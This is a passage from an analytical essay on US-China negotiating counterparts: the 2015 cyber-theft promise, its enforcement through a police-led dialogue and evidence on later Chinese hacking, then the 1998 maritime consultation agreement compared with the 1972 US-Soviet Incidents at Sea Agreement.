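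The third paragraph concerns *norms*, rules of conduct that states accept without necessarily making them law. Both sides welcomed a July 2015 report by a United Nations group of governmental experts and agreed to create a senior experts group between them. In *What Do the Obama-Xi Agreements Mean for Cyber?*, McConnell explained that "welcome" in diplomatic usage is warmer than "note" but well short of "endorse." Glaser and Vitello list a promise not to attack each other's critical infrastructure in peacetime among the summit's results, but the fact sheet contains no such promise between the two countries, which only welcomed a UN report that recommends one.

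The last paragraph creates the High-Level Joint Dialogue. The fact sheet gives it the job of reviewing how quickly and well each side answers the other's requests, with a hotline for escalating disputes over those requests. That job does not explicitly cover the promise not to steal. The two American co-chairs, Lynch and Johnson, described a broader job in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement by Attorney General Loretta E. Lynch*, which presents the dialogue as a way to ensure that both governments keep the commitments, including the one on theft. The narrower job suited a police ministry much better, because answering requests is ordinary police work.

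### China's account of what it had promised

As China saw it, the promise did not require it to change anything. In an interview that the Wall Street Journal published on September 22, Xi said that the Chinese government "does not engage in theft of commercial secrets in any form." He then told an audience in Seattle that it would not do so in the future. McConnell also read the text as restating what both governments already claimed about themselves. The promise was easier for Xi to make because he could meet the American demand for a public statement without admitting wrongdoing.

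Xi did give up something when he agreed to a text based on the distinction between political and commercial spying, which Li Baodong had dismissed as an American invention fifteen months earlier. According to Glaser and Vitello, some Chinese analysts criticized Xi for this, though not publicly.

Beijing soon presented the concession differently. At an internet conference in December 2015, Segal noted, Xi listed the theft of trade secrets alongside "cyber surveillance" and other offenses, and complained of double standards. That allowed China to cite the new norm against the United States. Xinhua reported the same month that Chinese investigators had found the OPM theft to be a criminal case rather than a state operation. The Americans did not comment on that finding. But the Chinese foreign ministry's list of results from the December talks stated the central promise in almost exactly the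 American wording, including the intent test. The two governments disagreed about past events and about what else deserved condemnation, but they did not publish conflicting versions of the promise.

### Why the police ministry led

The September text did not name the Chinese chair of the dialogue, requiring only an official "at the ministerial level." McConnell, then at the EastWest Institute, expected Lu Wei, the head of the CAC, to chair it. This was a reasonable guess, since Lu was the minister who dealt solely with the internet.

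China chose Guo Shengkun, the minister of public security, who was also a state councilor and so outranked most ministers. No Chinese official publicly explained the choice, but the likely reason is the work involved. The text's first paragraph calls for criminal investigations and electronic evidence, which a police force can provide but an internet regulator mostly cannot. Guo's ministry was also the closest Chinese equivalent to the departments the American co-chairs ran, Justice (which includes the FBI) and Homeland Security.

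The first meeting took place in Washington on December 1, 2015. The U.S. Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2015) lists seven bodies in Guo's delegation: the Political and Legal Affairs Commission, the MPS, the MSS, the foreign ministry, the justice ministry, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), and the state internet office. The commission's presence helped because Guo could not give orders to the MSS, whereas the commission oversaw both the MSS and his own ministry.

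No one in the Chinese delegation could make commitments for the military. The May 2014 indictment had named five PLA officers, but the delegation that came to discuss preventing such thefts included no one from the PLA, the CMC or the MND. Guo could promise to investigate civilian hackers but not PLA Unit 61398. To get the PLA to stop, American negotiators were relying on Xi to pass his own promise down through the CMC.

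Several things may explain the officers' absence. China could not easily bring them to discuss thefts it said they had never committed. The Americans had agreed in 2013 to keep commercial theft apart from military matters. They did not list the Defense Department as a participant in December either, although some of the intelligence agencies that attended may have been part of it.

The MPS came to see the dialogue as more than a police forum. Zhejiang Online (2016), a Chinese news site, reported that at the third meeting, in December 2016, Guo said the two countries should keep it as the "main channel" for discussing cyber issues and credited its progress to the personal involvement of both presidents. That ambition would have made him a convenient counterpart on many subjects, but as police minister he had no authority over the military.

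### The separate group on norms

The experts group on norms was another way to bring in the military, and Segal called it imperative that the group include PLA members. It first met on May 11, 2016. Wang Qun, the foreign ministry's director-general for arms control, led the Chinese side, and Painter again led the Americans, according to Xinhua's *China, US discuss intl norms of state behavior in cyberspace* (2016). Both brought defense officials, Wang from the MND and Painter from the Pentagon. This only partly met Segal's request, because the MND speaks for the Chinese military abroad but does not command its hackers.

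The two delegations discussed norms, international law and *confidence-building measures*, steps such as notifications and exchanges that make a rival's intentions easier to read. They agreed to meet again within six months. In an article published for the occasion, Wang wrote about building international norms on principles that included peace and sovereignty.

| Meeting | Chinese lead | Other Chinese bodies named | Defense officials on the Chinese side |
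|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber working group, July 2013 | Dai Bing, MFA | None | Military officials eligible, according to an American official |
| Meng's visit, September 2015 | Meng Jianzhu, Political and Legal Affairs Commission | MPS, MSS, justice ministry, CAC | None named |
| High-Level Joint Dialogue, December 2015 | Guo Shengkun, MPS | Political and Legal Affairs Commission, MSS, MFA, justice ministry, MIIT, CAC | None named |
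| Senior experts group, May 2016 | Wang Qun, MFA | MPS, MIIT, CAC | MND |

In 2013, China insisted on discussing theft and military cyber matters separately within one working group. The two subjects remained separate after the counterparts changed. By 2016, each had its own forum, and Chinese defense officials appeared only in the one that did not handle theft.

### What produced the deal

Dai, a mid-level diplomat, made no progress with the working group in ten months, while Meng, a Politburo member, had a framework in four days. Meng had higher rank, but he also faced a threat of sanctions that Dai had not faced, because the order that made it credible did not exist until April 2015. Comparing the two cases therefore cannot separate the effect of rank from the effect of the threat.

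Obama's own dealings with Xi are a better test, and they show that access to the right person was not enough. Obama had been seeking a promise on commercial theft since the two met at Sunnylands, a California estate, in June 2013. Carlin says in The Cyberlaw Podcast's *Episode 248* that Obama raised it with Xi so often that it became an irritant. No Chinese official had more authority to make the promise than Xi, but for two years he did not make it.

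The threat of sanctions explains the timing better. Carlin said that China's "absolute belief" that sanctions were coming led Xi to negotiate, after the indictment and the arrest in Canada of Su Bin, a Chinese citizen accused of conspiring to hack Boeing, had already shown that Americans would act. Carlin had helped bring the indictment, so he had reason to think well of it, but the order of events supports him. Rice delivered her warning, Xi then offered an envoy, and the promise followed within a month. The state visit gave the threat a deadline, since announcing sanctions in September would have spoiled a ceremony that Xi cared about.

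Xi's wish to control the military's hackers probably made the promise easier for him to make. MIT Technology Review described Chinese hacking groups as decentralized and sloppy, and said several sometimes broke into the same target without apparent coordination. A leader trying to impose order had his own reasons to dislike this. In a report excerpted by China Digital Times (2016), the security firm FireEye noted that Xi had worked to centralize cyber operations since taking power in late 2012. According to officials quoted in Roll Call's *Chinese Military Reduced American Hacks American After Indictments* (2015), the PLA had already scaled back its commercial theft after May 2014, well before Meng's trip.

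In testimony to a commission that advises Congress, Kozy (2022) lists reasons why the leadership came to prefer the MSS to the PLA for hacking. Private firms had repeatedly exposed PLA units, the MSS had less moonlighting after an earlier disciplinary campaign, and a military reorganization had long been planned. China announced that reorganization at the end of 2015, which Kozy calls convenient. But a reorganization planned for years cannot explain why Xi made his promise in September 2015 rather than a year earlier or later. Explaining the timing still requires the sanctions threat and the visit.

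Xi's reforms may also explain who came to Washington. According to The Christian Science Monitor, the security firm CrowdStrike reported after the deal that Xi was giving the MSS and the MPS more power over China's digital operations. If that shift was already under way in September, Xi sent the ministries that were taking over the work, and the change of counterpart resulted from his decision about the hackers rather than causing it. But CrowdStrike was interpreting a secretive system from outside, and Meng's delegation may simply have been chosen to discuss crime.

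The choice of counterpart mattered more for the practical side of the deal, because Dai's foreign ministry had no detectives to assign to cases and no power to arrest anyone. Meng's delegation and the Americans identified specific cases in September, and Guo's delegation reviewed progress on them in December.

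## Whether China kept the 2015 cyber promise

In the 2015 understanding, China made two promises that can be checked against events. It promised to help with American hacking cases and not to steal business secrets for its companies' benefit. There are signs that it gave some help for a year or two. Commercial theft fell a long way, though much of the fall came before Xi made the promise, and it later rose again.

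### Arrests, requests and a hotline

The hackers China arrested just before Xi's visit are the best evidence that its police would act on an American request. Nakashima and Goldman (2015), in *In a first, Chinese hackers are arrested*, reported that American agencies had drawn up a list of people they wanted detained, partly to find out whether Beijing was serious. The suspects had allegedly stolen commercial secrets to sell or pass to Chinese state-run companies. The MPS had announced about 15,000 other cybercrime arrests that August, but the victims in those cases were Chinese, according to Brookings' *Does America want China arresting hackers?*

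American officials could not tell whether China had changed its policy or was just trying to get through the visit without sanctions. One said the proof would be cooperation when no state visit was coming up. They also hoped for public trials, but China had not even announced the arrests. Beijing had arrested hackers under American pressure before, as Krebs on Security (2015) pointed out, so the step was less new than it looked.

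Trials would have been awkward for Washington too. Chinese prosecutors would have needed American evidence, which might have revealed how American agencies tracked the suspects. The Brookings commentary also described a risk in the promise to help with each other's investigations. Suppose China asks for help with ten intrusions, one of which is a secret American operation against the Chinese military. If Washington helps with the nine ordinary crimes but refuses to help with that one, Beijing can guess who was behind it.

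The High-Level Joint Dialogue then set up procedures for handling requests. The U.S. Department of Justice published the results of the first round. Later results appear in a *Joint Summary of Outcomes* (2016) and in the department's *Third U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2016).

| Round | Main results |
|---|---|
| December 2015, Washington | Guidelines on what a request for help should contain and how quickly to answer it |
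| June 2016, Beijing | Procedures for the hotline and a plan to test it by September; a favorable review of April's tabletop exercise, in which officials talked through invented incidents |
| December 2016, Washington | Launch of the hotline; continued status reports on cases; a proposal to exchange malware samples and malicious internet addresses regularly |

Police forces need arrangements like these to work together, and setting them up in fifteen months was respectable. But none of the three summaries gives the number of requests either side made or answered, or describes anyone using the hotline in a real incident. The Americans also used the meetings to press China on theft. Suzanne Spaulding, the Homeland Security official who led the delegation to Beijing in June 2016, said they brought up the promise in every conversation.

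The dialogue continued under President Trump with a new name. Guo Shengkun again led the Chinese side at the only known round of the renamed dialogue, on October 4, 2017. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue* (2017), the two sides reaffirmed the 2015 promises and planned to keep using the hotline. The agenda now covered deportations, drugs and fugitives as well as hacking. When Trump visited Beijing that November, he and Xi promised to respond to "outstanding requests for assistance," according to the White House, so some requests were evidently still unanswered.

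One of them probably concerned Boyusec, a security firm in Guangzhou. American prosecutors had secretly indicted three of its workers for hacking Moody's Analytics, Siemens and the GPS company Trimble. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the material they stole from one victim between December 2015 and March 2016 included trade secrets, so the theft began less than three months after Xi's promise. The department asked China at the October dialogue to investigate the firm and stop it. CyberScoop's *DOJ reveals indictment against Chinese cyberspies that stole U.S. business secrets* quotes a spokesperson saying that the department got "no meaningful response." Prosecutors made the charges public in late November, ten days after Boyusec dissolved. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said he was not aware of the case and that China opposed all hacking, according to The Wall Street Journal's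 *U.S. Takes Aim at Chinese Hacking* (2017).

The Americans waited less than eight weeks after the dialogue, which is short for a criminal investigation but long enough for a useful reply. The security firm Recorded Future was highly confident that the hacking group it linked to Boyusec belonged to the MSS, although the indictment alleged no government connection. If Recorded Future was right, the Americans had asked the police minister to shut down an operation run by a ministry he did not command, and he may have been unable or unwilling to do it.

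The two sides had hoped to meet again in 2018 but do not appear to have done so, and neither government announced when the exchanges stopped. Late that year, the U.S. Department of Justice still listed better Chinese responses to requests for legal assistance among its goals.

### How far the hacking fell

The most detailed figures on theft come from FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016), a study of 72 groups that the firm suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. The study covered February 2013 to May 2016 and drew on FireEye's investigations of break-ins, its monitoring of clients' networks and data from its security products. The firm counted a compromise only when hackers had entered a victim's network from outside. It found 262 compromises, 182 of them at American organizations.

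FireEye also charted how many compromises were active each month. Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less* gives more than 70 for April 2014, 40 for July 2015 and fewer than five for May 2016. The monthly numbers add up to far more than 262, so FireEye presumably counted each break-in in every month it lasted. News reports that described these as new attacks per month were probably wrong, and the decline may partly reflect shorter break-ins.

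FireEye dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the deal, and Goldsmith (2016) noted in *U.S. Attribution of China's Cyber-Theft Aids Xi's Centralization and Anti-Corruption Efforts* that most of the drop came before it. Active compromises fell by about 30 in the fifteen months after April 2014, then by about 30 more over the summer of 2015 alone, reaching 10 a month by early September, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* (2016). So nearly half of the fall came in the weeks when the White House was preparing sanctions and Xi was preparing to travel.

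FireEye suggested that this second drop may have been an attempt to avoid bad publicity during the visit. The count stayed below 10 through the following spring, so any such restraint lasted beyond the visit.

The hacking continued. FireEye saw 13 groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. One group spent months inside an American technology company's network and collected files on navigation software, probably to copy them out of the network. Others broke into four firms in the semiconductor business, although FireEye did not see them take anything.

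Figures like these come from *telemetry*, the data that security products and monitoring teams collect on customers' networks. A security firm can see hackers enter a client's network, move between machines and package files. It can't see break-ins at companies that aren't its clients, and its counts for the latest months tend to be too low because victims often take a long time to discover an intrusion. Above all, it can't see who reads the files afterward, and whether a theft broke the 2015 promise depended on how China used them. FireEye acknowledged that navigation technology could serve military, security or economic ends, and that it could not tell which without knowing how China used the data.

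FireEye had little to gain from a decline in Chinese hacking. Its chief executive blamed the Obama–Xi deal for weak sales in November 2015, according to Fortune (2015), and its executives blamed the downturn in Chinese activity when they announced layoffs the next August. Executives explaining poor results may overstate such a decline. But the director of the National Security Agency and the head of the CIA, who had access to classified intelligence, also said in 2016 that Chinese attacks had declined.

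FireEye's rival CrowdStrike, however, had reported on October 19, 2015, that hackers linked to the Chinese government had attempted intrusions, the first only a day after the deal (*Chinese kept hacking after pact with US*, 2015). Its software had blocked attacks on seven customers, five in technology and two in pharmaceuticals, according to the magazine *CFO*. The national security blog emptywheel (2015) objected that this did not prove a violation, because the promise concerned the use of stolen information. Blocked attacks are especially poor evidence on that point because they yield no information to use.

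In April 2017, CrowdStrike co-founder Dmitri Alperovitch told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese hacking of American companies had fallen by more than 90 percent in a year and a half. A year later he said China had been expanding its theft of intellectual property throughout 2017, according to Axios' *China broke hacking pact before new tariff fight* (2018). The two periods overlap by several months, so the revival was probably small at first, or hard to detect.

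### The military cut back and the MSS carried on

In November 2015, current and former American officials told the Washington Post that the PLA had quietly begun dismantling its economic espionage after the indictments of May 2014 (quoted in Wittes 2015, *Maybe Those Chinese Cyber Espionage Indictments Weren't So Dumb*). They said that PLA leaders, with Xi's approval, had reviewed the military's hacking, cracked down on officers who sold stolen information to companies on the side, and tried to stop collecting data that national security did not require. Officials and private analysts said the MSS was still carrying out significant commercial espionage.

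This is close to the opposite of what the matching-authority explanation predicts, since the MSS had a seat in the dialogue and the PLA did not. A fair defense of the theory is that the PLA's retreat began before the dialogue existed, so its absence from the meetings could not have mattered. But that does not explain why having a seat did so little to restrain the MSS.

Mattis (2015), in *Three Scenarios for Understanding Changing PLA Activity in Cyberspace*, set out three possible explanations while the change was under way. The PLA might be leaving commercial espionage because it did not help win wars. It might be stopping only officers' private work for companies, in which case its hacking would decline slowly and some targets with military uses would get more attention. Or the leadership might have decided that the PLA's hackers were too exposed and handed the work to the MSS, which outside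 analysts considered more skilled and which could use deniable contractors. Mattis wrote that Xi's promise was hollow if this third explanation was correct.

Later evidence supports parts of all three. At the end of 2015 the PLA put most of its hackers into a new Strategic Support Force directly under the CMC, and The Strategist judged that they had probably turned from commercial work to preparing for war. *China's spies for hire* reported that Xi moved responsibility for hacking to the MSS after the PLA's sloppy attacks. A simple handover would have left the total roughly unchanged, but FireEye's count fell by more than 90 percent. The MSS either stole less than the PLA had or was much better at hiding it. FireEye did not publish a breakdown by agency, which would have helped to settle the question.

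### What caused the decline

The proposed causes predict different dates, and none fits the whole record.

| Proposed cause | When detected break-ins should fall | How well this fits |
|---|---|---|
| Indictment of PLA officers | From mid-2014, mainly in the PLA | Fits the first drop |
| Sanctions threat | From late summer 2015, in every agency | Fits the second drop, but the MSS kept stealing |
| The deal itself | From late September 2015, in every agency | Comes after most of the decline |
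| Military reform and the drive against corruption | Gradually from 2013, mainly in the PLA | Fits the PLA's retreat, but not a sudden drop in one summer |
| Better concealment | After public exposure, with hidden break-ins surfacing later | Fits some later cases, but activity stayed high for a year after the exposure of Unit 61398 in February 2013 |

The PLA's formal reorganization came too late to have caused either large drop. Preparations for it may have had an earlier effect, since Alperovitch said China was physically bringing its hackers together. James Lewis thought Xi's drive to modernize the PLA and reduce corruption explained China's compliance better than the promise did.

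Goldsmith combined the indictment and the reform in a way I find persuasive on the PLA, if less so on the summer of 2015.

He argued that American disclosures showed Xi what his own subordinates were doing and so helped him control them. John Carlin, the prosecutor behind the indictment, had similarly suggested that not everyone in the Chinese government may have known what the others were doing. On this reading, the Americans were giving Xi useful information more than coercing him.

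Signs of a single order from Xi to all of China's hackers are harder to find. FireEye saw no coordinated change in how the groups operated. One group used the same tools against chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States from mid-2014 to June 2016. Another seems to have stopped attacking American organizations, but it kept using servers in the United States and broke into organizations in Taiwan, India and Japan. These groups may have taken orders from different authorities, or in some cases from no one.

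The indictment and Xi's discipline campaign probably caused most of the PLA's retreat, and the threat of sanctions probably caused much of the second drop. The deal may still have had some value in helping to keep the numbers low afterward.

### The accusations of 2018 and after

In March 2018 the US Trade Representative (USTR), whose office was building the case for tariffs, found that China conducted and supported intrusions into American companies' networks to take trade secrets, technical data and negotiating positions. The Strategist considered the evidence for theft after 2015 rather limited, because most of the incidents in the findings were older. In an update that November, USTR asserted that the theft had become more frequent and sophisticated since March. Its evidence included, according to FreightWaves' *USTR*, a security firm's report of a sharp rise in attacks on manufacturers,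 which does not by itself establish who the attackers were or what they wanted.

In December 2018, American prosecutors charged Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, two members of the hacking group APT10. According to the Department of Justice, they worked for a company in Tianjin and acted in association with the MSS's bureau there, in a campaign that ran from about 2006 to 2018. In remarks published by the department, Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein said the activity violated China's 2015 commitment. Washington had for some time avoided directly accusing China of breaking it, according to Geller in Politico.

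A case unsealed in 2021 comes closer to meeting the intent test. The U.S. Department of Justice identified three of the four defendants as officers of the MSS's provincial arm in Hainan. Prosecutors alleged that much of what the group stole between 2011 and 2018 was of significant economic benefit to Chinese companies, including information that would spare them long and expensive research. Even so, the benefit to companies does not quite prove that the thieves took the information for that purpose, and defendants who stay in China never have to answer the charges in court.

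China has consistently denied the allegations. In December 2015, the week of the first dialogue, a foreign ministry spokeswoman dismissed "unfounded accusations" of intellectual property theft.

Christopher Painter, who had negotiated for the State Department, said in October 2018 that it was no surprise that the agreement had deteriorated along with the relationship (Taipei Times, 2018). The timing fits this only roughly, because Alperovitch dated the revival to 2017, before the tariff fight began. *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm* (Burke, 2021) suggests that Xi may have seen the promise as a personal one that ended when Obama left office. But Xi reaffirmed it to Trump in November 2017, so he was at least willing to make it again.

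Burke also suggests, more convincingly, that Chinese leaders may have regarded stealing technology with both military and civilian uses as a matter of national security. The Trump administration made that argument easier by treating economic security as part of national security. Christopher Porter of FireEye thought the deal had "definitely worked" but had set a narrow rule that Beijing then worked around.

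On the available evidence, China reduced commercial theft substantially and kept it low for a year or more after the promise, but never stopped completely. Judging by the American cases, it then probably broke the promise through the Ministry of State Security (MSS) and its contractors, though nobody outside China can prove the purpose of each theft.

### Whether the police could have enforced the promise

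The MPS did not command the PLA's or the MSS's hackers. The Political and Legal Affairs Commission could in principle have passed instructions to the MSS, but there is no public evidence that it did.

Even the minister of state security may not have had full control. The Tianjin and Hainan cases involved local arms of the MSS, which report to local authorities as well as to Beijing. The hackers were often contractors. Adam Segal said in The Christian Science Monitor's 2016 article *China bolsters state hacking powers* that freelancers were probably moving back and forth between the MSS, the MPS and criminal networks. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, two hackers in another case worked both for the MSS and for their own gain.

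Contractors were private citizens, so the police could have arrested people at a registered company like Boyusec, as they had arrested the hackers on the American list in 2015. But they needed permission from above to act against people who were useful to another ministry. Beijing may have given that permission in 2015, when sanctions were close, and withheld it two years later.

The MPS also had its own hackers to protect. CrowdStrike reported in early 2016 that the ministry, which mostly handled policing and censorship at home, was also operating abroad and training hackers at its police university. In March 2025, American authorities announced charges against 12 Chinese nationals, including MPS officers and employees of a private company, according to NCIS, the US Navy's investigative service. The company was i-Soon, a hacking contractor whose documents, leaked a year earlier, showed contracts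 with Chinese public agencies, according to The Record. The other defendants included two members of the hacking group APT27, who had allegedly hacked for profit since as early as 2013. Beijing rejects such allegations and says it cracks down on cyberattacks, GPS Daily reported.

The i-Soon charges do not show that China broke the 2015 promise, which allowed spying for the state. They matter more for the choice of counterpart because, if they are true, an American request for help against such a contractor could have gone to the contractor's own customer, the MPS. The MPS is very large, and the officers who hired hackers may not have been the ones who answered foreign requests, but a minister would still have had good reason not to let one group investigate the other.

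### Intrusions the promise did not cover

According to ITIF (2025), an American technology think tank, commercial theft has continued through a system that combines hacking with recruited employees and Chinese companies' American subsidiaries. ITIF considers insiders the most damaging channel. The 2015 promise covered only theft by hacking, so China could have kept it and still obtained the same secrets through insiders.

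The largest recent disputes concern hacking that a ban on stealing trade secrets for companies does not cover. In the Salt Typhoon campaign, hackers broke into American telecommunications companies and obtained senior officials' calls and text messages. The United States also practices this kind of espionage, as SecurityWeek's *China Admitted to Volt Typhoon Cyberattacks on US Critical Infrastructure* noted. In another campaign, Volt Typhoon, hackers entered power, water, transportation and other networks, where they could cause disruption in a crisis.

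In *Cyber Redlines and China* (May 2026), Vish wrote that Chinese military hackers were still inside American infrastructure. She proposed that Washington treat their presence in systems with no espionage value as unacceptable, whatever their intent. Such a rule would be far easier to enforce than the 2015 promise, because investigators would have to find the hackers but not determine why they were there.

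American officials raised the Volt Typhoon intrusions with China at a secret half-day meeting in Geneva in December 2024. The Wall Street Journal, citing current and former American officials, reported that Wang Lei, a senior cyber official at China's foreign ministry, linked the intrusions to American military support for Taiwan. Neither Wang nor his colleagues directly said that China was responsible, according to the passage quoted in Security Affairs' *China admitted its role in Volt Typhoon cyberattacks on U.S. infrastructure*. But most of the Americans present took the remarks as a tacit admission and were startled after years of denials, according to Schneier on Security's *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon*.

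Wang's ministry did not run the hackers and could not have ordered them to stop. But Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the security firm SentinelOne, thought a Chinese official would acknowledge such intrusions only on instructions from the top of Xi's government, according to WLS-AM (2025). If Cary was right, a diplomat with no control over the hacking could still deliver an authoritative message about it. The Americans understood the message as a warning to stay out of a conflict over Taiwan, and such a warning works only if the hackers keep their access.

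## How the Chinese military became the counterpart for maritime safety

The PLA was not part of the cybercrime dialogue, but it supplied most of the Chinese delegation in the talks on safety at sea. Its participation was easier there because China could hardly deny that the planes and ships meeting American ones off its coast were its own, whereas it did deny that its officers stole trade secrets. China also had its own reasons to avoid a collision.

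### Encounters in the mid-1990s

On October 27, 1994, aircraft from the American carrier *Kitty Hawk* found a Chinese nuclear submarine in the Yellow Sea and began tracking it with sonobuoys, floating devices that listen for submarines. China sent two fighters to intercept the American planes. Nobody fired, but the two sides never spoke to each other, and the encounter ended only when the submarine returned to its base at Qingdao. This account comes from Zhai's (翟) *中共與美國海上軍事安全磋商機制之研究*, a Taiwanese study of the MMCA's first ten years, which also cites press reports that a Chinese official warned the American military attaché in Beijing to expect "defensive reactions" next time. Publicly, China's foreign ministry expressed concern but made no protest.

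After this and other encounters, the Clinton administration proposed talks on how to keep them from escalating. Defense Secretary William Perry supported the idea, and Pentagon officials started on the details. The proposal failed, partly because the two governments were quarreling over trade and human rights and partly because the PLA, which the Americans knew they needed as their counterpart, showed little interest.

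In March 1996 China held large military exercises near Taiwan, and the United States sent two carrier groups to the area. Both sides were careful, but many ships and planes were operating close together. Zhai thinks that after this crisis Admiral Joseph Prueher, who led the US Pacific Command, probably made the proposal that became the MMCA, though the exact timing is unconfirmed.

American thinking drew on experience with the Soviet navy. Naval commanders traditionally have a lot of independence, and Zhai argues that impatient captains had caused most incidents at sea, often without authorization, while political leaders had seldom intended to take such risks. If that is right, a promise from a head of state is not enough unless it also reaches the captains, and a navy is much better placed to ensure that than a foreign ministry.

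China wanted the agreement partly for safety, since an accidental war would have damaged its economic plans. Zhai also stresses status. By signing, the US Navy would implicitly accept the PLA Navy as a rival of equal standing, which would help the PLA Navy within a military that the army had long dominated.

### The 1972 agreement with the Soviet Union

The obvious model was the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which Washington and Moscow signed in May 1972. Through the 1960s, American and Soviet crews had bumped each other's ships, flown low over them and practiced attacks on them. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing everyone aboard, after making several close passes by an American carrier, as Pedrozo (2012) recounts in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*. Washington had proposed talks two months before the crash. Moscow did not accept until November 1970,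 according to the Federation of American Scientists.

Once the talks began, the negotiators needed only two sessions of nine days each. Smith's *Incidents-At-Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* attributes this speed to naval staffs conducting the talks as a practical discussion, away from political attention. Navy Secretary John Warner signed for the United States. Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, who signed for the Soviet Union, commanded the Soviet navy, so he could order its captains to comply.

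The agreement regulated behavior that the other crew could see. A pilot who performed aerobatics over an American ship broke the rules whatever his reasons, so the two navies could avoid the arguments about intent that later kept arising over the cyber understanding. Pedrozo writes that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years. He also says the agreement almost eliminated unsafe flying and ship handling between the two forces. That seems too generous, because Zhai cites a count of about 40 serious incidents in the year to June 1983.

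When the United States and China were negotiating in the 1990s, some people wanted an agreement like the US–Soviet one. The State and Defense departments refused, according to Pedrozo, who worked in the Pentagon's policy office during the talks and thinks they were right. One of his reasons is that China, unlike the Soviet Union, disagreed with the United States about the law of the sea. The Soviet Union had a global navy and, like the United States, wanted to sail almost anywhere. China wanted foreign militaries to stop gathering intelligence in its *exclusive economic zone* (EEZ), the waters up to 200 nautical miles from its coast where it controls fishing and other resources. The United States maintains that it may operate there without permission.

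Pedrozo feared that China would use negotiations over conduct to win that argument. The Soviets had similarly demanded a minimum distance between the two sides' ships and aircraft, and the Americans had refused. He expected China to ask for a minimum distance from Chinese territory, and then for fewer surveillance missions, until there were none.

He also considered new rules unnecessary. The current International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, the basic traffic rules for ships, were not yet in force in 1972 but took effect in 1977. And he worried that the gain in status that Zhai thinks attracted China could help the PLA Navy claim more of the defense budget. He made this case in 2012, after years of further incidents, so it is an imperfect guide to officials' thinking in 1997. But the EEZ dispute and the collision rules already existed in 1997.

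### The negotiation

American and Chinese defense leaders started shaping the agreement when General Chi Haotian, the defense minister, visited the United States in late 1996. They had settled it in principle by October 1997, when President Jiang Zemin came to Washington and he and Bill Clinton announced it in a joint statement. In December, Lieutenant General Xiong Guangkai, a deputy chief of the PLA's general staff, initialed the text with Walter Slocombe, the Pentagon's undersecretary for policy. Cohen and Chi signed it in Beijing in January 1998.

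Chi signed for a ministry that commanded no forces, but he was also a vice chairman of the CMC, which gave him more authority than his ministry had. Xiong came from the staff that then ran the PLA's operations for the CMC. With Jiang's public approval as well, the Chinese side had all the authority to commit that the Americans could have wanted, although it was promising very little.

### What the MMCA requires and what it leaves out

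The agreement has nine short articles, reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database's *Agreement Between the Department of Defense of the United States of America* (1998). The two ministries agree to "encourage and facilitate, as appropriate" consultations between their delegations. Besides the annual meetings and working groups, Article II provides for special meetings on matters of particular concern.

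Both sides must agree to every item on the agenda of an annual meeting, so either can keep a subject off it. A special meeting also needs both sides' consent, so neither could compel the other to discuss a collision after it happened. A party that cannot take part in a meeting need only give written notice. The heads of delegation sign a summary of each meeting, and the two governments keep everything else confidential. Zhai regards the lack of publicity as a strength because it lets naval officers talk about practical matters without an audience, though it also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the officers are doing so.

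The suggested topics include search and rescue, how ships should communicate when they meet, and how to interpret the collision rules, but the MMCA sets no rules on any of them.

| Subject | 1972 US–Soviet agreement | 1998 MMCA |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | The US navy secretary and the commander of the Soviet navy | The two defense ministers |
| Steering | Ships must follow the collision rules and stay well clear of each other | The collision rules are a suggested topic |
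| Threatening behavior | No simulated attacks, aerobatics over ships or lights shone at a ship's bridge | No rule |
| Surveillance | Ships on watch must keep a safe distance, with no figure given | No rule |
| Warning of dangerous activities | Normally three to five days ahead | No rule |
| Reports of incidents | Each navy informs the other's naval attaché | No duty to report; special meetings by mutual consent |
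| Annual meetings | Review how the two sides have carried out the rules | Discuss whatever both sides agree to discuss |
| Civilian ships | A 1973 protocol bans simulated attacks on them | No rule |

The 1972 agreement deliberately left out a figure for a safe distance. It set up a committee to study whether fixed distances would work, according to Raynova (2016), in *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area*. Like the MMCA, the agreement also did not limit where either navy could go or how often. American negotiators wanted no such limits in either agreement because they would have heavily restricted US surveillance missions.

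The MMCA does not oblige anyone to answer a call during a crisis. Neither did the 1972 agreement, but its reporting channel required each navy to give the other an account of a collision afterward. The Vienna Document, a set of European security measures that Raynova also describes, goes further and requires a government to reply within 48 hours when another asks about unusual military activity. According to the Congressional Research Service, the PLA did not agree to a defense hotline with the United States until November 2007, almost ten years after the MMCA.

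The early US–China working groups laid useful groundwork, but the officers moved slowly from discussing topics to practical steps. Soviet and American negotiators, by comparison, had agreed on a full set of rules in eighteen days. At the first US–China working group, in San Diego in December 1998, a senior naval captain led each delegation, and they discussed signals, the law of the sea and the collision rules. Over the next eighteen months the two sides prepared a joint study of navigation safety, which mostly examined international rules that already applied to them both. They then began another study, on how ships within sight of each other could communicate.

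People also disagreed about what the forum was for. A 2004 Naval War College paper, excerpted in UNCLOS Debate's *U.S. and China have established a bilateral forum to resolve differences*, treated it as a place to settle disputes over the law of the sea, including military activities in the EEZ. But in an announcement of a later working group, U.S. Indo-Pacific Command described the talks as "not designed to resolve areas of disagreement." The second description fits the participants better, because a naval officer can explain how his crews read the collision rules but cannot change his government's view of its maritime rights. According to Zhai, the two sides had by 2006 taken the EEZ dispute to a separate channel between Pentagon policy officials and the MND's foreign affairs office.

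### Who sits at the table

Besides the admiral or general who heads each delegation, Article II provides for officials from the defense and foreign ministries, officers from military headquarters, and "professional officers engaged in activities at sea." Pacific Command, renamed Indo-Pacific Command in 2018, has usually led the American delegation, and PLA Navy headquarters the Chinese one.

| Meeting | Head of the Chinese delegation | Head of the American delegation |
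|---|---|---|
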